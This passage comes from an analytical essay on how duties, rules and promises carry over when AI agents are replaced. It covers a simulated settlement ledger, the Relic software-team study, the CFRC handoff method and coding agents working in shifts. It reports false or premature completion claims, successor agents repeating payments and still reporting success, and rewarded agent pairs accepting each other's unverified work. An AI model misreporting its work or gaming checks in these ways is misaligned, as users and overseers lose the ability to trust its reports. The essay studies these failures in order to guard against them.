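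The panel may have done better because it had access to the settlement's own account of events. That would fit Advani's finding that only 3 per cent of failures came with a false claim of success in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Advani cautions that more environments of this kind are needed to establish the cause. If ready access to the record does explain the panel's accuracy, the panel's claims are an even poorer guide to how the check would handle claims from a careless agent.

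A scripted false report that a duty was done would have tested the completion check, and it would not have been hard to arrange. In a separate experiment, Marsden and colleagues tested the ledger in a similar way by telling the native minds about ore that had never existed. Minds set to trust the source, or to skip the trust test altogether, believed the report and spent the week trying to act on it. The ledger rejected all 5,455 of their attempts.

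### Retrying, and waiting for a lease to lapse

Copperhollow also uses leases, and in one condition a lease blocked a haul. The native minds attempted the haul 42, 41 and 39 times in the three runs, and the ledger rejected each attempt as a reservation conflict. On the same seeds, the panel hit the conflict 1, 1 and 3 times and then stopped trying.

Marsden and colleagues had already tested the native minds with two kinds of refusal. Agents given the full reason for each refusal met 41.7 refusals per run on average, and agents given only a generic failure signal met 39.0. Both groups resumed hauling between minutes 66,036 and 66,044, once the lease had lapsed. So the lapse allowed the work to resume, and nothing the agents learned from the refusals sped it up. Oddly, the agents with the generic signal finished the week with 24 accepted acts and the better-informed ones with 16, and Marsden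 and colleagues could not find the cause.

The panel didn't keep trying, which is plainly better than making forty futile attempts, and the researchers report this as a defeat for their own design. They don't claim that the model understood the refusal. The panel responds to events, whereas the native minds act on a schedule, so perhaps nothing prompted the panel to try again.

An agent that stands aside for a lease still has the duty and must return to it when the lease lapses. The native minds never stopped trying, so they were bound to notice the lapse. For the panel, the study gives no time at which hauling resumed. An agent that treated "reserved" as final would have an exemplary record of refusals, but the haul would remain undone and the duty would stay on the ledger.

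### A water shortage with every duty in force

The settlement also publishes a weekly verdict on whether it had enough water, based only on the water draws recorded in the ledger. The verdict was "defaulted, low 5" in the three runs with flooded memories and "defaulted, low 3" in the three control runs with intact memories.

Marsden and colleagues use the difference between 5 and 3 to show that damage inside an agent's mind can affect public history, because the flooded agents made fewer accepted draws. They never define the number, but the higher figure went with fewer draws, so it presumably measures how far or how often the water fell short. In a seven-day run, it might count days. The paper uses "defaulted" to label the outcome of a public target, and the label does not establish that any particular inhabitant violated a commitment.

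Even so, the control runs are more instructive about replacement. No agent in them was killed, replaced or damaged, and all five posts were filled for the whole week. No agent attempted anything invalid, so the ledger rejected nothing, and all five properties held. But the settlement missed its water target in every run. The five native minds together made only 16 to 18 accepted acts of all kinds in a week, and none of the five properties required them to do more. Checking only that each post was filled and each duty was on record would have revealed no problem.

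What a successor would owe after such a week depends on the type of duty. In the logic of legal rules, *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) separates achievement obligations, whose content must hold at least once while the obligation is in force, from maintenance obligations, whose content must hold at every instant. Sending an invoice is an achievement obligation, while keeping a cistern from running low is a maintenance obligation, so if the cistern is dry for an hour, a later delivery does not undo the violation. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) adds the term "perdurant" for an achievement obligation that remains in force even after it has been violated.

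Suppose each inhabitant owes a fixed number of draws a week, one of them falls two short, and a new agent takes its place on Monday. If the obligation is perdurant, the new agent inherits the two missing draws with the post and owes them on top of this week's quota; otherwise it owes only the quota. The ledger would show the same draws and the same default in both cases, so the new agent could not tell from those entries what it owes, and the duty itself has to specify whether missed draws carry over. Marsden and colleagues do not say how Copperhollow treats a missed week.

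### How much of this the design guarantees

Marsden and colleagues raise the objection that they built a ledger to have five properties and then found that it had them. They reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and that it is still worth testing whether a database does so under load.

That reply is fair where the ledger was actually tested. It rejected thousands of invalid acts, and in six runs a session was killed at a point where its replacement could have repeated finished work. The reply does not help with false completion claims, for the reason already given. And since the ledger checks each act against the state of the world, regardless of which mind attempted it, it would have been surprising if replacing the mind had broken the check. But the ledger could only make duties available to successors, not guarantee that they would act on them. In the restart test,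 processes without their predecessors' private memory did take up the duties and resume work. I think that would be the finding to build on if there were more evidence for it.

The finding rests on three runs with native minds and three with the panel. The native minds are deterministic, so their three matching runs are weaker evidence than three independent trials would be. The panel was a single model running at a single speed. Marsden and colleagues stopped a pilot with another model because the other model changed the pace of decisions about sixfold.

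The ledger also has access to the complete state of its world, which few real records have. A billing company's ledger could confirm that an email went out, but not that the attached invoice was correct. Physical work is even harder to verify. The automatic checks in *RUIBench*, which rely on the robot's sensors and cameras, agreed with human-verified labels in 88.6 per cent of cases overall, but in only 80.0 per cent when checking whether the robot had put an object in the right place. A ledger that relied on checks like these would sometimes record work as done when it wasn't.

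A complete record of events does not settle who is responsible for them. In separate experiments, saboteurs cut the supports in Copperhollow's mine at night, and a tribunal had to explain the collapses. The ledger held the true cause, which the researchers used for scoring, but the tribunal worked from tool marks and the inhabitants' beliefs. It blamed an innocent inhabitant in 44 of 107 verdicts on sabotaged rock faces. The number fell to 4 after the researchers added one rule that kept track of the reading each new alarm had replaced.

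Copperhollow's duties are standing ones, more like the instruction to answer billing questions within a day than the invoice due on Friday. None of the reported tests has one agent promise another something by a set time and leave a successor to deliver it. The settlement itself supplies the standing duties. The ledger could presumably also hold a promise that an agent makes in conversation, but only if someone entered it, and many of the models that Tang and colleagues tested failed at that step.

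Outsiders cannot yet rerun the experiments because the researchers have not released the software. The researchers were testing their own system, and they work at Taniwha, a venture-stage company that sells an engine for giving agents beliefs and memory. They published the futile hauls and the comparison they lost to the panel, which counts in their favour.

No agent in the study had anything to gain by getting around the ledger. The minds that believed in the non-existent ore kept attempting the same impossible act and didn't look for another way to get it accepted. Agents working for a reward can behave differently, as Cahyono's pairs did when they began to accept each other's unverified work for points. An agent rewarded for each duty marked as done would have a reason to look for false claims that the record of progress doesn't contradict. The 2,581 true claims did not test the ledger's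 check against such false ones.

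## Software teams whose rules are attached to roles

In Relic, a system from September 2026, agents write some of their own duties, whereas the inhabitants of Copperhollow received theirs from the settlement. Eight members, each using a language model, run a simulated software company for 336 steps. Their roles cover leadership, implementation, reliability, review, documentation, customer feedback and coordination. When a problem keeps recurring, a member can propose a rule against it. Once the team adopts the rule, it belongs to the organisation and applies to whoever holds the roles it names.

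Like most programmers, each member edits code on its own branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to mainline, the team's shared version of the program. Automatic tests, called continuous integration or CI, run on the change, a colleague reviews it, and somebody merges it. The main results count only code that reaches mainline, not finished code that is still on a private branch.

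### The history of one rule

Relic's developers traced one rule through a run in which a team using GPT-5.6 Terra built a small storage program, Mini Blobstore. Parts of the program kept failing to work together. One team member, M01, rejected a pull request that lacked tests, and CI then reported broken interfaces in several other pull requests. At step 12, another member, M02, proposed the rule that a pull request changing a public function or a call between modules could merge only if its review record listed every such change, matched each one to the written specification, and showed that the relevant tests had passed.

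Proposals like this begin after recent failures, when the model reflects on what is going wrong and suggests improvements. Relic turns a suggestion into a proposal if it is urgent enough, has two supporters, recurs across two episodes of work, or has the founder's endorsement. It then checks that the proposal is based on recorded events, requires only actions that members can take, and doesn't duplicate an existing rule. To be adopted, a proposal needs two supporters, two different approvers, at least three steps of review, and a score of at least 0.6 from the model's own evaluation. If approvals are still missing after 24 steps, the system can supply them, so an adopted rule does not always reflect the members' decision. The team adopted M02's proposal at step 21, without approvals supplied by the system.

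When the team adopted the rule, Relic compiled it into a binding, a form that its runtime could check. The runtime is the program that carries out the members' actions. It first refused a merge under the rule at step 26. The team amended the rule at steps 33 and 59 through the same approval procedure, and the runtime refused merges more often after each amendment.

During the run, the runtime enforced the rule 211 times against 12 pull requests. Eleven of them merged between 15 and 112 steps after their first refusal, usually with further changes. The twelfth never merged, although an agent in the reviewer role had approved it and the team had tested its latest version 87 times. The rule never blocked the other 65 merges in the run.

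The team never retired this rule. A retired rule no longer applies, but its history is kept. In 60 runs with two of the models, teams adopted 405 rules of their own and later retired only 12. New members may therefore inherit many rules whose origins they did not see, though 264 of the 280 rules that stayed in use included a record of the problem that prompted them.

### How a rule reaches a new member

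A rule specifies what triggers it, which work it covers, which roles are responsible, what steps and evidence it requires, what exceptions it allows, and what happens when somebody breaks it. Because it names roles rather than individual agents, it applies to a new agent from that agent's first step, without anyone delegating anything.

In Relic, a scoring program, not the language model, chooses a member's next action. It ranks the available actions on 32 features, such as a task's priority, the member's skills, and the risk of breaking a rule. The model then writes the code or the message. An adopted rule changes the scores, directs work to the responsible roles, and lets the runtime refuse an action that breaks it. The model also sees the rule's text when it writes code, and only this effect depends on a newcomer understanding the rule.

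Relic keeps a role's rules outside the agents, so the rules are not rewritten each time a new agent takes the role. The eighth agent gets the same rule as the first, unless the team has amended it. By contrast, in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a chain of eight agents that briefed one another with short notes got about as far as a single agent had after four turns, mostly because each agent wrote its note from the previous one. Requirements can also soften as agents pass them on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a missing security approval that should stop a document from leaving the company but is described to the next agent as a formality to complete later.

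### What replacement erases

Relic's design draws an unusually clear line between what belongs to a member and what belongs to the organisation. When a new agent takes over a role, the two sides fare differently:

| What the old member had or used | After replacement |
|---|---|
| Private memory, reflections, ideas for improvements and accumulated experience | Erased |
| Private workspace, including drafts, branches and unshared test results | Erased |
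| Marks showing which messages it had read or acknowledged | Erased |
| Its own commitments | Erased |
| Shared work: tasks, issues, documents, code, boards and messages | Can remain |
| Responsibilities: task owners, reviewers, approvers and lines of authority | Remain |
| Adopted rules and the records of their use | Remain |

The design describes commitments in a single line, as a member's "promises, requests, and unresolved obligations". It has no fields for a commitment's creditor, condition, deadline or status, although a rule has fields ranging from its trigger to its exceptions. The scoring program considers deadline urgency, but as a feature of tasks, not commitments. An operator who wanted to save a departing member's promises would have no standard record to copy.

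Suppose an implementer promises the documentation member a worked example by step 150, and the company replaces the implementer at step 140. The promise still stands because the documentation member hasn't released anyone from it. The new implementer takes over the role's duties immediately but doesn't know about the promise. The replacement procedure doesn't delegate the promise or warn the documentation member, who still expects the example.

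A rule can sometimes lead a successor to keep its predecessor's promise by coincidence. If the old implementer had promised a colleague the missing tests for a pull request, M02's rule would still block the merge until somebody supplied the evidence, and the successor might write the tests for that reason alone. No rule required the worked example, so nothing would prompt the successor to write it.

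The messages might help, since they can stay as shared work. With the read marks gone, a colleague's old request would presumably look new to the successor, which might act on it. The predecessor's reply promising to do the work would be in the colleague's inbox.

Task ownership is less clear than it looks in the table. The organisation's records list an owner for each task, but Relic's procedure for creating a fresh member starts it with no tasks. The design doesn't specify how to resolve this conflict if a member is replaced in the middle of a project. One of Relic's rules forbids opening a pull request unless every task linked to it has an owner. The runtime only checks that the owner field is filled in, so a task would pass even if its owner had just been reset and had no memory of it.

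A similar problem arises with another rule, which lets a change merge only if a current team member other than its author has approved it. If a replacement reviewer gets a new identifier, its predecessor's approval stops counting and somebody has to review the change again. If it keeps the old identifier, the approval remains valid, although the replacement has never seen the code. An operator would have to decide which is right, and the answer probably depends on whether the approval belongs to the role or to the agent that gave it.

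A team could instead pass on unfinished business explicitly. In *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a workspace for teams of Claude Code agents, the handoff command packages a task's progress, the files touched, decisions, open questions and the reason for the task. A promise might well appear among the open questions. However, the receiver does not have to follow the suggested next steps, so it can learn of a promise from the package without being obliged to keep it.

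### Whether the rules improved delivery

The main study tested whether teams that write rules deliver more working software. It covered ten products. Five were new programs to build from a specification, and five were existing open-source libraries that needed repairs and new features. Each product ran with three models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), three random seeds and four arrangements, for a total of 360 runs. The arrangements were a single agent, an ordinary team of eight whose model chose each action, the same team with the scoring program, and Relic, which added the rules to the third arrangement.

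The primary measure was the percentage of contracts completed. A contract here is a group of hidden tests for one requirement, not a promise between members, and a team completes it only if every test in the group passes on mainline. Relic teams completed 19.76 per cent of contracts, compared with 14.06 per cent for the matched teams without rules, a gain of 5.71 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.97 to 8.55). Three secondary measures rose by 6.6 to 7.7 points. The gain on complete contracts was 8.2 points with Opus, 4.9 with Terra and 4.1 with DeepSeek, though only Terra's interval includes zero.

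The developers calculated these intervals by resampling the three seeds for each product and model. The intervals therefore show how much results vary across repeated runs of the same products, but give little indication of how the rules would work on other products. Even with rules, the teams left four-fifths of the contracts incomplete.

The choice of comparison also matters. On the five existing libraries, with Terra and Opus, Relic completed 30.3 per cent of contracts and the matched team 23.4 per cent. The ordinary team, without the scoring program, reached 28.3 per cent. Much of Relic's gain on these products thus recovered ground that the matched team had lost to the ordinary one. The ordinary team was very expensive, however. It used an average of 43.9 million tokens per run across all ten products, compared with 6.5 million for Relic. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads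 and writes.)

Relic also used 74 per cent more tokens than the matched team, which averaged 3.75 million. To allow for this, the developers scored each Relic run at the last checkpoint before it had used more tokens than its counterpart. Relic was still ahead by 7.45 points (interval 3.49 to 10.93), slightly more than its lead at the end of the runs. The tokens it used after that point apparently gained it no further contracts.

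The Mini Blobstore run illustrates the benefit of rules. The Relic team merged 76 pull requests and passed 28 of 35 hidden tests, while the other three arrangements passed none. The ordinary team had all eight roles filled and took about 200 actions every 48 steps, but it ran CI 651 times on only 12 versions of its code and merged nothing after step 48.

But Mini Blobstore is unrepresentative. It was the only one of the ten products on which Relic teams did worse than the matched teams. Their contract completion rate on it was 6.67 points lower across three seeds and two models.

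### Declared and verified completion

Members also mark issues as complete on a shared board, and the rules did not make these declarations more accurate. With Terra and Opus, the hidden tests confirmed 48.4 per cent of the issues that Relic teams declared complete, compared with 54.0 per cent for the matched teams and 56.7 per cent for the single agent. Relic teams still delivered more verified work.

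Members could not see the hidden tests, so a declaration that the tests didn't confirm was not necessarily dishonest. Many Relic teams had nevertheless adopted rules requiring evidence before anyone called an issue resolved. Checks on merging and releasing code evidently don't prevent premature entries on the board. A successor that trusted its predecessor's "complete" would have been wrong about half the time.

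### Text rules and executable rules

A team can write a rule as prose for agents to read or as a check that the runtime enforces. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that the difference is fundamental, because a model follows an instruction in its prompt only with some probability, whereas ordinary code runs a required step every time. This matters particularly when an operator changes the model behind a role, because compliance with a prose rule may change, while a runtime check blocks the same action whichever model is in the role. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that compliance varied sharply between models and with the wording of the rule. Gemini 3 Flash complied with an imperative rule in every case, in 34 per cent of cases when the rule carried a low penalty, and in every case when the penalty was high.

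Relic's developers compared prose rules with executable rules twice. In the first experiment, 30 teams using Opus proposed, adopted and revised rules as usual, but the rules remained prose and had no effect on the scoring program or the runtime. These teams completed 15.03 per cent of contracts, compared with 22.20 per cent for teams with executable rules, a difference of 7.18 percentage points (interval 3.54 to 10.91). Opus teams with no rules of their own had completed 14.05 per cent in the main study, so prose rules seem to have helped very little. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of making rules executable, because each team developed its own rules, and the prose-only teams adopted 227 while the others adopted 321.

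The second experiment held the rules constant. The developers selected four concerns that recurred in earlier runs and turned them into six rules. Two cover ownership. Every linked task needs an owner before a pull request can open, and only a branch's owner may open a pull request from that branch. Two more cover CI tests. A failed test cannot run again until the code has changed, and code can merge only if its current version has passed. The last two require an independent reviewer and a full set of checks before release.

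Fresh teams using Terra then started work on the ten products. Thirty runs received the six rules as text, and thirty received the same text with executable bindings. For the comparison without inherited rules, the developers reused 30 runs from the main study. None of the teams could add or change rules. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Measure | No inherited rules | Rules as text | Executable rules |
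|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tests passed | 25.4 | 34.6 | 41.2 |
| Complete contracts | 18.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Tests of requirements never shown to the team | 11.1 | 11.1 | 25.9 |

On individual tests, executable rules beat text rules by 6.5 points (interval 0.7 to 15.6) and no rules by 15.8 (9.2 to 31.8). Token use per run was similar in all three groups. On complete contracts, however, text rules improved on no rules by nearly as much as executable rules did. In the first experiment, by contrast, prose rules barely improved on having none. The rules themselves may explain the difference, because the transferred ones were precise requirements that the developers had rewritten so that a program could check them, whereas the Opus teams relied on whatever they wrote for themselves. The two experiments also used different models.

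Neither experiment shows how often a model disobeys a written rule. All six transferred rules govern actions such as opening, testing, reviewing and merging, and in Relic the scoring program chooses those actions. It computes its features from the state of the work, so a rule that existed only as prose did not directly influence the choice. The model did receive the text when it wrote code, which may have helped. Teams with the text had 98 per cent of their code changes accepted, compared with 78 per cent for teams without it. Executable rules therefore have an advantage partly because they can directly influence the scoring program, while the text could not.

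The developers also tried executable rules on a single coding agent whose model chose every action. With six executable rules and three advisory ones, the agent's average score on 25 programming tasks rose from 64.2 to 70.9 per cent. The runtime refused only 40 actions, while the agent carried out 2,215. The higher score suggests that executable rules can help outside Relic's unusual design, but there was no text-only version for comparison.

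The runtime enforces an executable rule as coded, even if the code fails to capture what the team meant. *NOMOS* (2026) examines what goes wrong when a system enforces rules that a model extracted from prose. It cites an earlier system, AgentSpec, in which model-written rules for robots and other embodied agents had a precision of 95.56 per cent but a recall of 70.96 per cent. The rules were usually right when they applied, but they missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

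To make Relic's six rules executable, the developers also removed or rewrote clauses that involved timing or that the runtime could not observe. A clause such as "reply to the customer within two days" could have been removed, even though the deadline is the most important part of an outstanding promise.

### Why reused rules are not kept promises

Each new team started from the product's original code, and the developers deliberately excluded the earlier teams' code, memories and messages. The new members inherited no half-finished pull requests and no colleagues waiting for a worked example, so they had no predecessors' promises to keep. The rise from 25.4 to 41.2 per cent is therefore not evidence that an agent's obligations can survive its replacement.

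The experiment found that rules distilled from some teams helped other teams that had not written them. This goes beyond Copperhollow's restarts, in which new sessions recovered the settlement's own duties. But a high score was not evidence that a successor had completed its predecessor's unfinished work. The replacement procedure erases promises by design, so their loss is not a finding, and nobody counted how many the old members had made or measured what effect losing them had.

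Researchers could use Relic to test directly how replacing a member affects whether its promises are kept. Relic saves the state of the whole organisation every 24 steps, including each member's private state. Researchers could start two copies of a run from a checkpoint at which a member has outstanding promises, replace that member in only one of them, and count how many promises are fulfilled on time in each. They would first have to give each commitment a creditor, a deadline and a status.

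A team might also protect its promises with a rule. Ten of the 280 rules that stayed in use dealt with customers, linking customers' issues to owners and response dates. A similar rule could require members to enter every promise on the shared board with a response date and the role as owner. The entry would then outlast the agent that made it, and the rule would pass to each successor automatically.

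## A handoff in the middle of a task

Relic's fresh teams inherited rules but no unfinished work. A successor that takes over halfway through a job has a harder problem, because it must work out which parts of the user's request are already done. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that switch models to save money. A cheap model starts the task, and a stronger, more expensive one takes over if the task becomes difficult.

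### Paying twice or forgetting the receipt

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment succeeds, producing a receipt file called txn7.pdf. A second model takes over before the first has sent the file.

A successor that restarts the task will pay INV-42 a second time, while one that sees the payment and reports success will leave the recipient without a receipt. A simple warning is unlikely to prevent both errors, because a model told never to repeat an action may assume the receipt has been emailed too, and a model told to make sure everything gets done may pay again to be safe. The user's confirmation also binds the successor, so it could not have chosen a different invoice even if the handoff had come before the payment.

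Deng and colleagues call this point in a task a commitment frontier. By "commitments" they mean what is already settled, here the choice of INV-42 and the payment. In Singh's terms, the commitment to pay is discharged, but the commitment to send the receipt is still outstanding. Deng and colleagues call sending the receipt an open obligation.

Models make both errors. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models the records of tasks that another model had partly completed. In one task, the other model had already updated a customer's address and only a final report remained. Qwen 3.5 Plus received a note that the update was complete, but it repeated the update and never submitted the report. Such repeats were rare, occurring in 2 of 114 attempts by the six models across 19 tasks with an explicit note of this kind. The models had more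 trouble working out the state of the task. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9 per cent of tasks when it had the full history, and in 85.3 per cent when the researchers gave it the correct state directly.

Repeated actions seem to be much more common after something has gone wrong. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded runs, nearly all in a simulated shopping app, in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. The same agent continued the task, but like a successor it had to start from a half-finished state. They estimate that 24.6 per cent of these continuations did lasting harm (95 per cent interval 15.6 to 34.4). In the 30 harmful cases in their sample, the agent repeated an action in 20, deleted data in 4 and made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product, in 6. They counted only unwanted changes, not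 omissions such as a forgotten receipt.

### Finishing only what remains

Deng and colleagues define a correct continuation by three conditions:

Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

Here σ is the successor's sequence of actions, s is the state it starts from, F is the progress already fixed and O is the set of open obligations. The actions must be possible from the starting state, leave the fixed progress intact (Preserve) and fulfil every open obligation (Complete). A second payment violates Preserve, and a missing receipt violates Complete. The method for meeting these conditions is Commitment-Frontier Residual Completion (CFRC).

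CFRC determines what remains to be done before the successor proposes anything. Software reads the conversation, the current state of the system and the tools' confirmations to establish that the user chose INV-42, that the payment went through, and that txn7.pdf and a verified recipient exist. It then compares this progress with the original request and finds one open obligation, to deliver the file to that recipient. It records the results in a "contract" that lists the completed effects to protect, the facts the successor may rely on, the open obligations, the changes still allowed and the tools available. In this case, the contract allows the successor to send the file but not to make a payment. Fixed rules extract the obligations in the three benchmarks with structured requests, and a language model extracts them from customer-service conversations.

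The successor cannot change the contract. If it wrote its own list of remaining work, as coding agents often do in progress files, a receipt it forgot would be missing from both the list and the plan, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

Next, the successor must lay out everything it intends to do. Where possible, it works on a copy of the environment, so it can try sending txn7.pdf without a real email going out, see what the email tool returns, and plan a delivery check that uses the result. Without a copy, it plans with placeholders. CFRC turns the plan into a graph that links each step to the evidence it needs and the obligation it covers. The links point to the source of a value, not the value itself. For example, the email sent in the copy has its own identifier, so the planned delivery check uses whatever identifier the real email gets. CFRC does not add steps that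 the successor left out.

CFRC then checks the whole plan against the contract before the successor may change anything in the live system. It rejects a plan that pays again, because the contract no longer allows payment. It also rejects a plan that only checks the delivery status and reports success, because no step delivers the receipt. A guard that inspected one action at a time could stop the second payment, but it would miss an omitted email because there would be no action to inspect. After a rejection, the successor can try again within its budget, but the contract stays the same.

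Once CFRC approves a plan, it runs the steps in order on the live system and compares each result with the expected one. It accepts success only when live evidence shows that every obligation is fulfilled, so an email sent on the copy does not count. An obligation to make something happen, such as sending an email, stays fulfilled once it has happened, but a setting that the user wanted changed must still have the right value. If a live step fails, the attempt ends without undoing the earlier steps, and a later attempt needs a new contract based on the new state.

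### Success rates and costs

Deng and colleagues tested CFRC on five benchmarks. Two are the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. ToolSandbox tests how agents use tools whose actions affect later steps, and the study counted a task as a success only if the agent reached every milestone. According to Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026), STATE-Bench measures how much memory helps agents in business workflows such as customer support. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses replicas of companies' software interfaces and checks for both the required changes and unintended side effects.

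With GPT-5.4-mini as the first model and GPT-5.5 as its successor, CFRC averaged 70.8 per cent success across the five benchmarks. GPT-5.5 averaged 69.6 per cent when it did every task from the start. The table compares CFRC with the stronger model working alone:

| First model and successor | Difference in success rate (points) | Cost relative to the successor alone (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 | +1.2 | 34.6 |
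| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.9 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.5 | 44.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −5.0 | 57.4 |

For most pairs, CFRC gave about the same quality for much less money. The exception is Haiku, which on its own scored 22 points below Sol. CFRC preserves the first model's settled choices whether or not they were good, so a poor start limits what even a strong successor can achieve.

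### What each part contributes

Deng and colleagues handed the same half-finished tasks from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.5 in four ways, to test the parts of the method separately. If GPT-5.4-mini finished a task without a handoff, they counted its result in the results for all four ways.

| Arrangement | Average success (per cent) | Total cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 58.5 | 19.06 |
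| Implicit handoff: the successor simply continues | 58.9 | 68.82 |
| Contract only: the successor gets the contract but acts step by step | 62.1 | 47.06 |
| Contract and a complete plan | 65.4 | 45.25 |
| Full CFRC, with checks before and during execution | 70.8 | 38.80 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 69.6 | 107.84 |

With an implicit handoff, bringing in the stronger model more than tripled the cost but barely improved on the cheap model working alone. Adding the contract saved almost $22, probably because the successor no longer had to rediscover what had happened, but it raised success by only 3.2 points. Having the successor write a complete plan added another 3.3 points. The checks on that plan added 5.4, the largest gain from any one part. The checks can improve results as well as prevent damage, because a successor whose plan fails can write another while the live system is still unchanged.

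The averages don't show how much the results varied. Between the contract-only arrangement and full CFRC, success rose from 69.2 to 86.0 per cent on airline tasks, but only from 28.7 to 31.0 per cent on ToolSandbox. The samples also look small. The retail scores are consistent with a set of about 40 tasks, and only 20 per cent of them, or about eight, involved a handoff. Deng and colleagues ran each arrangement five times, which shows how stable the results are on these tasks but not how CFRC would do on others.

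They also don't report how many duplicate actions each arrangement produced, and the success rates are an imperfect substitute. Agent-Diff checks for unwanted changes, but Trofimov and Novikov cite an earlier study, Rubicon, in which τ²-bench's scorer accepted a duplicated refund. A τ²-bench retail or airline task might therefore count as successful even if the agent repeated an action.

There is more evidence about omissions. CFRC rejected 43 plans in the audited runs, all before the successor had changed anything in the live system. It rejected 25 of them for failing to cover the open obligations. Two of the 43 rejections were unnecessary. In a sample of 50 approved plans, Deng and colleagues found no live change that lacked supporting evidence, though a sample that small can't rule out such changes in a few per cent of approved plans.

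### When restarting is the better choice

The advice not to restart depends on actions being hard to undo. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied model switches in programming tasks, where an agent can discard its predecessor's edits. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued from Haiku 4.5's full history, it solved 69.2 per cent of tasks at an average cost of $1.61. Restarting with Opus would have solved 79.2 per cent for $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's discarded work. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, restarting was also more accurate but cost more.

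Keeping the predecessor's edits but deleting its conversation also improved results when a stronger model took over, but made them worse when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. A successor that has only the files must also work out what its predecessor did. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), giving coding agents a record of the earlier work cut the text they had to process by 42 to 63 per cent, although it had a smaller effect on how many tasks they solved.

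None of this makes it safe to restart the invoice task. Discarding the first model's conversation would not reverse the payment.

### Errors in the list of remaining work

CFRC can only enforce the obligations in its contract. In an audit, the contracts missed 6 of the 68 changes that users' requests required. The six were updates that the user had implied without naming the item to be changed. Later checks happened to block four of the affected tasks, but the other two ended in false reports of success. Deng and colleagues prove that a continuation accepted by CFRC satisfies its contract, given sound checks and valid evidence. The continuation satisfies the user's request only if the contract is also complete.

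The opposite mistake is to list finished work as open. This could happen if the payment goes through but the request times out just before the handoff. The first model would have no confirmation, so the contract would presumably list the payment as still to be made. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) describes tests in which one of the agent's actions returned an error that did not show whether the action had taken effect. Weaker models failed 34 per cent of the tasks they had passed without the error.

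Checking the account before paying again prevents a double payment only if the first payment has already arrived. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services, including billing. When an action had taken effect but its confirmation was lost, frontier models repeated it in only 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56 per cent. The agent checked, found nothing and tried again, and both requests went through. Agents reported success in 90 per cent of all runs with duplicates.

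A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service treats any later request with that label as a repeat of the first. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. A successor could do the same only if it received its predecessor's key, so a handoff record for the invoice should include the key as well as the payment's apparent status.

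The contract also covers only one user request. If the first model had offered, unasked, to remind the user about next month's invoice, the contract would not cover that promise. The contract has no separate field for a deadline or for the party that owes the work, and CFRC assumes that the successor has the authority to act. If CFRC stops without sending the receipt, the user is still owed it, but the method doesn't assign the job to anyone else.

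### A third and a fourth successor

Deng and colleagues tested only one handoff per task, so how their method would work over a longer chain can only be inferred. Much would depend on whether each new contract came from the original request and the full record, or from the previous contract. If each contract had a 91.2 per cent chance of keeping any given open obligation, the rate in the audit, and lost obligations were never recovered, an obligation that stayed open throughout would have a 76 per cent chance of reaching the third successor and 69 per cent of reaching the fourth.

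Rebuilding the contract from the full record each time should reduce this loss, although a method that misses an implied request once may miss it again. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* offers some support for rebuilding, from a test with a chain of eight agents. Letting each agent consult the full record when it wrote its note recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss on the tasks where the loss was largest, while telling agents to keep a structured ledger made little difference. However, those agents were passing on rules they had worked out themselves rather than promises.

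False records could also spread. Li and colleagues point out that if one model wrongly reports an operation as complete, a later model may skip it. CFRC's requirement for live evidence should make this less likely, provided that it applies to every successor in the chain.

Failed attempts would complicate the handoff further. Suppose the second successor emails txn7.pdf but its delivery check fails. If the record confirms that the email went out, the third successor can tell that it should repeat only the check. If the email request itself timed out, the third successor faces the same uncertainty as with the delayed payment.

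Settled choices would also accumulate. The user confirmed INV-42, but a successor might choose between two email addresses on its own. Two handoffs later, the record may no longer show who made that choice. A contract that protects every earlier choice would protect a model's guess as firmly as the user's decision.

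## Coding agents that work in shifts: task claims and stale locks

Some software projects already pass through far longer chains of successive agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which started with a fresh copy of the project and no memory of the others. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel. The agents kept their shared knowledge in files, tests, and git, which stores a project's code and its history.

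### Sessions that declare the project finished

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), by Justin Young, compares a long-running agent's work to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a short request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai chat site, it failed in two ways. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in the project, a new session would see that much of the site already worked and declare the job done.

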